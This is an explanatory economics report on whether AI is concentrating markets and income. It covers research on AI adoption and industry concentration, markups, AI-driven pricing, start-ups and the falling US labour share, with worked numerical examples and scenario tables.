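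Anthropic's spending commitments could raise or lower prices. Tully describes $630 billion of computing contracts, 70 percent of which (about $441 billion) Anthropic cannot cancel. It will need much higher revenue to pay for them. But if it ends up with unused capacity, serving another customer will add little to its costs, so it will have a strong reason to cut prices. At present it is short of capacity, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of computing under expensive short-term arrangements.

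To show that AI companies were taking a larger share of the gain, researchers would need to know what existing customers pay for the same work. A higher total bill is not enough, because a firm may be using AI more or buying a better model. Stronger evidence would be a seller charging existing customers more at renewal while offering new customers lower prices, or firms staying with a seller when an equally good model costs much less. If those firms' profits fell as their AI fees rose, that would suggest the seller was taking gains the firms had previously kept.

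AI companies' financial results can also help show how much of the gains they capture, although a rising profit margin could come from lower costs as well as higher prices. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third.

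## Does the early evidence predict more concentrated income and markets?

The early evidence does not support a confident prediction about either markets or incomes. Between 2010 and 2018, US industries that hired more AI specialists became more concentrated among their largest firms, but this link almost disappeared between 2019 and 2025. Workers' share of US income fell to a record low in 2026, but AI probably explains only a small part of the fall.

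Industry concentration is the share of an industry's sales that goes to a few firms, and income concentration is the share of all income that goes to a few people, such as business owners and top earners. One can rise without the other. If a thousand small firms each replaced most of their staff with AI, their owners would receive more of the income, but no firm would dominate the market. Conversely, a dominant firm owned by pension funds could spread its profit among millions of people.

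Concentrated sales can also shift income away from workers. Suppose an industry's leading firm pays workers 50 percent of the value of its output, while its smaller rivals pay 70 percent. If the leader grows from 40 to 50 percent of the industry, workers' share of the industry's output falls from 62 to 60 percent, even though no firm has changed the share it pays its workers.

### Large firms pulled ahead before generative AI

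Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used online résumés to count AI specialists at listed US companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. During that period, companies mostly used AI to make predictions from data. Companies whose share of AI specialists grew by one standard deviation more saw sales grow by about 20 percent more and employment by 18 percent more. Companies that were larger at the start tended to gain more.

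These firms grew by developing new products, and filed more trademarks and product patents. Their sales per worker did not rise, and neither did their markups (the ratio of a product's price to the cost of producing one more unit).

Growing firms might have had more money to spend on AI, so the researchers looked at firms' old recruiting links with universities that were strong in AI research. Firms with such links could hire AI specialists more easily once those universities began training more of them, and these firms also grew faster. This makes it more credible that AI helped individual firms grow.

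The evidence on whole industries is weaker. In industries where AI hiring grew one standard deviation more, the largest firm's market share rose an extra 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. Babina and colleagues caution that these industries may have differed from others in ways unrelated to AI.

Large firms gained most from earlier kinds of AI, possibly because they had more data to train it on. That advantage may matter less with generative AI, since a small firm can pay for a chatbot that another company has already trained.

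### The link with concentration has faded

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) repeated the industry comparison with data up to 2025. They measured AI adoption by the share of firms' job advertisements that listed AI skills. Nationally, this share rose from about 0.5 percent in 2010 to more than 2.5 percent in 2025.

The table shows how much more each outcome changed in industries where AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more. The concentration index is the sum of firms' squared market shares, so it gives large firms extra weight.

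| Outcome | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| Concentration index | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |

Neither link with concentration is statistically significant in the later period. The link with markups is significant in that period but only weakly significant in the earlier one.

The new results rule out a link as strong as the one Firooz and colleagues found for 2010–2018, but not a smaller one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the largest firm's share in 2019–2025 runs from about −2.4 to +2.6 percentage points. The increase of 1.4 to 2.2 points that Babina and colleagues found would fall within that range, although the two studies measured AI differently.

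Job advertisements may also have become a worse measure of AI use. In the 2010s, a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire someone to build it. Now an accounting practice can give all its staff a chatbot without advertising any AI jobs, and would count as a firm without AI. Such errors could make a real link between AI use and concentration look weaker, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same measure is still clearly linked to markups.

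The sales data cover only listed companies, so they miss most small firms and start-ups. Firooz and colleagues also label their paper an incomplete draft, so the estimates could change.

### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues built a model to explain the change. In the model, firms must pay a fixed cost before they can use AI, for example to train staff and reorganise work. At first, only the most productive firms, which are also the largest, gain enough to justify this cost.

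When AI becomes cheaper, large firms that already use it expand their use, lower their costs and take customers from rivals. Some smaller firms also start using it and win customers back. While few firms use AI, existing users' gains outweigh those of new users, so concentration rises. Once enough smaller firms adopt it, concentration falls.

Suppose an industry has a leader with sales of $40 million and six rivals with $10 million each. AI lets any firm that adopts it sell 20 percent more, and for simplicity the extra sales do not come from the other firms.

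| Firms using AI | Leader's sales | Industry sales | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $100 million | 40% |
| Leader only | $48 million | $108 million | 44% |
| Leader and three rivals | $48 million | $114 million | 42% |
| All seven | $48 million | $120 million | 40% |

A study that ended when only the leader had AI would wrongly predict a lasting rise in concentration.

In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey put US adoption at about 18 percent around the end of 2025, so Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce concentration. Concentration still rises and then falls with adoption when they let firms improve AI with their own data, which favours large firms.

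This forecast depends on the United States having just passed the peak. The fitted model has an adoption rate of 15.2 percent, almost exactly at the turning point, rather than the 18 percent it was meant to match. Surveys of executives have found adoption rates of around 70 percent, and a model fitted to those might have a different turning point.

The timing also matches the model only partly. Adoption was probably below 15 percent for most of 2019 to 2025, and at that level the model predicts that AI still increases concentration. The link between adoption and concentration should have weakened as adoption approached the peak, but the data show almost no link over the whole period.

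The model also does not include mergers. If large firms buy the smaller ones that use AI well, concentration may not fall even when adoption is widespread.

### Higher markups without higher concentration

In the model, markups can keep rising after concentration starts to fall. If AI spreads because it gets cheaper or better, firms that use it pass on only part of their cost savings, so their markups rise. If it spreads because it gets easier to set up, more small firms with low markups adopt it, and the average markup eventually falls.

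Firooz and colleagues conclude that cheaper and better AI has been the main cause so far, because the link with markups has stayed positive. Consistent with this, an OECD quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, as AI sellers competed for customers.

Customers can gain even when a firm's markup rises. Suppose a product costs $8 to make and sells for $10, a markup of 1.25. AI cuts the cost to $7, and the firm lowers the price to $9.50. The markup rises to 1.36, but the customer and the firm each gain 50 cents.

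Part of the measured increase in markups could come from accounting. Firooz and colleagues calculated markups from sales and the cost of goods sold, which leaves out overheads. Suppose a firm with $100 in sales and $80 in production costs replaces $5 of production wages with a $5 AI subscription that it records as overhead. Its measured markup rises from 1.25 to 1.33, although its prices and profit have not changed.

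Developing AI may increase market power more than using it does. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant link between the use of older kinds of AI and market power. But markups grew faster where firms patented more AI inventions, especially in information and communication technology. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated. For generative AI, the evidence is mixed and only descriptive, and suggests opportunities for smaller firms but also advantages for firms that are already more capable.

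### Using AI to set prices

Firms can also raise markups by using AI to work out how much customers will pay. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, measures AI use in pricing by counting job advertisements that mention both. The share of pricing jobs that mentioned AI skills increased more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and large firms were more likely to advertise such jobs.

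When the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs rose by 1 percentage point, its sales grew just over 1 percent more, its employment nearly 3 percent more and its markup 0.3 percent more. On these figures, sales per worker did not rise, so higher productivity is not an obvious explanation for the higher markup. This does not show that AI pricing caused the growth, since firms already doing well may be more likely to invest in it.

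*The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2024) explains these patterns with a model in which a firm buys AI to learn about demand for its product. Suppose a product costs $5 to make, and one customer would pay $15 for it and another $12. A firm that must charge both the same price earns the most at $12. If AI lets it charge each customer the most they would pay, its profit rises by $3, all from the first customer, without it producing anything extra. In other cases, separate prices let a firm serve a customer who could not afford its usual price, so some customers gain.

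This form of AI could therefore increase profits without raising productivity. Most of the evidence on it predates ChatGPT and covers firms that advertised for specialists, not those that bought ready-made pricing software.

### Will start-ups keep markets competitive?

Generative AI may also make it easier to start a firm. According to an OECD note, it can reduce the skills people need to enter a market. For example, a designer who knows little about contracts or bookkeeping could use AI for the first drafts and pay a professional only to check them.

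Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition* describes research by Jose Carreño, an economist at Oregon State University. By 2025, start-up activity in industries highly exposed to AI was about 9 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend. The increase included incorporated businesses that planned to hire employees, not only freelancers.

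Prices in the exposed industries have also grown more slowly than in other industries since about 2021, and the gap widened in 2025. This fits the idea that new firms increase competition, but the gap opened before ChatGPT came out. The pandemic changed both prices and the kinds of businesses people started, so it may explain part of both results. Weak hiring in exposed occupations could also have led some people who couldn't find jobs to start businesses.

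More start-ups do not necessarily reduce concentration, because their effect depends on how many survive and grow, and on who owns them later. If 1,000 new firms each sell $100,000 a year in an industry with annual sales of $10 billion, their combined market share is 1 percent. *Competition in the age of AI* found that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups, which can reward the founders but removes possible competitors.

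### The labour share was falling before AI

The labour share is the part of income that workers receive as pay. In the United States, it fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind this divergence largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and tighter cost control. In the second quarter, output grew 1.7 percent while hours worked rose only 0.3 percent, and pay was flat or slightly lower after inflation. Higher oil prices contributed to that inflation, so part of the fall could reverse if pay catches up.

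The longer history supports Daco. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US labour share fell by slightly more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the paper through its Anthropic Institute.

AI is also used for too little work so far to explain a large fall in the labour share. Based on data on AI use, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI could affect 14 percent of work tasks in mid-2026 and was used for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. With that figure, their model gives a fall of about 0.2 percentage points under their mildest assumptions and 0.8 under their harshest.

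AI could have contributed in ways this calculation leaves out, for example if employers held down pay because they expected AI to replace workers later. Highfill and Samuels found that workers' share of the value of output fell in 2022 and 2023 in the US industries that used AI most, but this was mostly too early for generative AI to be the cause.

Daco expects technological change to favour large firms at first. In the 1990s, a few technology companies invested early and received the early profits. Cheaper software then raised productivity across the economy, and wages rose afterwards. The same could happen with AI, but it requires much more capital, and the owners of that capital will expect a return.

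### How automation could change the labour share

Korinek and colleagues modelled three possible paths for the US economy to 2030, without calling them predictions or saying how likely each one is. In their model, a worker who uses AI to do a task faster still gets paid for it. When AI does the task alone, the payment goes to the owners of the capital that runs it. New tasks for people can make up for some of the lost ones.

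A simplified version of their formula, which leaves out smaller effects, is

labour share ≈ 60% × (1 − q × a × (1 − n))

Here 60 percent is the starting labour share, q is the share of work tasks done with AI, a is the fraction of those tasks that AI does without a worker, and n is the number of new human tasks for each automated task. In the middle scenario, q is 0.12, a is 0.75 and n is 0.25, which gives a labour share of 56.0 percent, compared with 56.1 percent in the full model.

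| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fraction of those done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' total income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
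| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The labour share depends on how people use AI as well as how much they use it. Suppose AI is used for 12 percent of tasks, as in the middle scenario, but works alone on only half of them, and one new human task appears for every two it automates. The formula then gives a labour share of 58.2 percent instead of 56.0 percent. The gain in total factor productivity would be roughly the same in both cases, because it depends on how much cheaper each task becomes, regardless of whether a person or AI does it.

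Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports both the model's starting value of 60 percent and the record low of 52.8 percent. The 60 percent is a conventional value based on a different measure, so comparing the two numbers does not show that the economy has already passed the middle scenario and is halfway to the extreme one.

### A smaller share of a larger income

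Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If workers' share of income falls from 60 to 50 percent while the economy grows by 30 percent, their total income still rises by 8 percent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. In their model, which assumes competitive markets, automation raises wages as long as the labour share is above a level that depends on the amount of capital per worker.

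Korinek and colleagues also find that wages depend on how readily investors supply extra capital, such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. If investors supply capital more slowly, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower, because capital is scarce and its owners can charge more for it. If they supply as much as the economy needs without requiring a higher return, the average wage is 30.1 percent higher.

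The average also combines losses in some occupations with gains in others. In the extreme scenario, wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and 17.9 percent of the workers from those jobs are unemployed. Wages in all other jobs are 33.6 percent higher. If an office job paid $1,650 a week without AI and a construction job paid $1,000, they would pay about $1,460 and $1,336 in this scenario. The pay gap between people with jobs would nearly close, even as owners received a much larger share of total income. This result depends on robots not taking over much physical work by 2030.

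How much a lower labour share concentrates income depends on who owns the capital. Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 30 percent of all pay and 70 percent of all capital income. If the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, their share of total income rises from 46 to 52 percent. If everyone owned an equal part of the capital, the same fall would make incomes more equal.

The scenarios assume perfect competition among the firms that sell final goods, so they leave out some of the market power that Firooz and colleagues study. If AI also raises those firms' markups, the labour share could fall further than the model predicts.

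According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), every standard model of automation and growth implies that the labour share eventually falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. These models describe what would happen near the limits of automation, so they are of little use for predicting the next few years.

### Why workplace trials cannot settle the question

Workplace trials can measure how much AI speeds up a task. Korinek and colleagues based the speed-up in their scenarios partly on Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's support-centre results. They had to use different data or assumptions for the other numbers that determine the labour share.

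A trial usually gives AI to some workers while wages, prices and the number of competing firms stay much the same, but these would change if every firm adopted it. Suppose ten firms each have a tenth of a market, and one of them adopts AI and increases its share to 12 percent. The other nine cannot all do the same, because the shares would add up to 120 percent. If all ten adopt AI, prices may fall while market shares stay the same. A trial at the first firm would measure that firm's gain correctly but would not reliably predict the effect on the industry.

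A similar problem applies to pay. If AI lets new staff at every employer match experienced workers, pay may fall everywhere, and a trial at one firm would not show this.

The firms in trials are also unusual because they agreed to test AI, they keep detailed records, and many are large, like Microsoft, Accenture and the 66 firms that tested Microsoft 365 Copilot. Whether markets become more concentrated depends largely on small firms that have not adopted AI yet. In the European data on AI adoption, productivity gains went mainly to medium and large firms, so trials at large firms may overstate the gains small firms would see.

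Most trials also test tools that help workers do their jobs, and the participants keep those jobs throughout. Such trials can't show what happens to the labour share when AI does the work alone, as many people already use it. Korinek and colleagues cite data on Claude in which users delegated the whole task in about half of chat conversations and about three quarters of requests sent through other software. Delegating a task doesn't mean a worker has lost a job, but these figures show that trials of assistants leave out a large part of how people use AI.

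A better experiment would assign AI to whole markets. Researchers could offer free AI tools to every accounting firm in some randomly chosen towns and to none in others, then track prices, pay, new firms and market shares for several years. This would capture the effects of competition between local firms. It would still miss effects that spread across the country, such as an accountant in one town losing clients to an AI service based elsewhere. Firms in the comparison towns could also buy the tools themselves.

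### More equal agents, less equal incomes

Skill gaps within a job can narrow while overall inequality rises. Suppose a support firm has one owner, five weaker agents and five stronger agents. An AI assistant brings the weaker agents nearly to the level of the stronger ones. The firm stops paying extra for skill and, as contracts come up for renewal, pays every agent $42,000 a year. It also earns an extra $50,000 from new clients, after paying for the AI.

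| Yearly income | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each weaker agent | $40,000 | $42,000 |
| Each stronger agent | $60,000 | $42,000 |
| Owner | $200,000 | $330,000 |
| Owner's share of the total | 29% | 44% |

The pay gap between agents has disappeared, and the weaker agents earn slightly more than before. But the agents' total pay has fallen by $80,000, and the owner now earns almost eight times as much as a weaker agent, up from five times. A trial that compared only the agents would correctly show that AI had made their pay more equal, but it would miss the wider gap between them and the owner.

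The stronger agents could prevent this if other employers still paid $60,000 for their skills, but those employers can buy the same assistant. Competition might instead force the firm to pass the owner's extra $130,000 on to its clients through lower prices. The owner would then earn $200,000 again, but this would be 32 percent of the total, a larger share than before AI, because the agents' combined pay would be lower.
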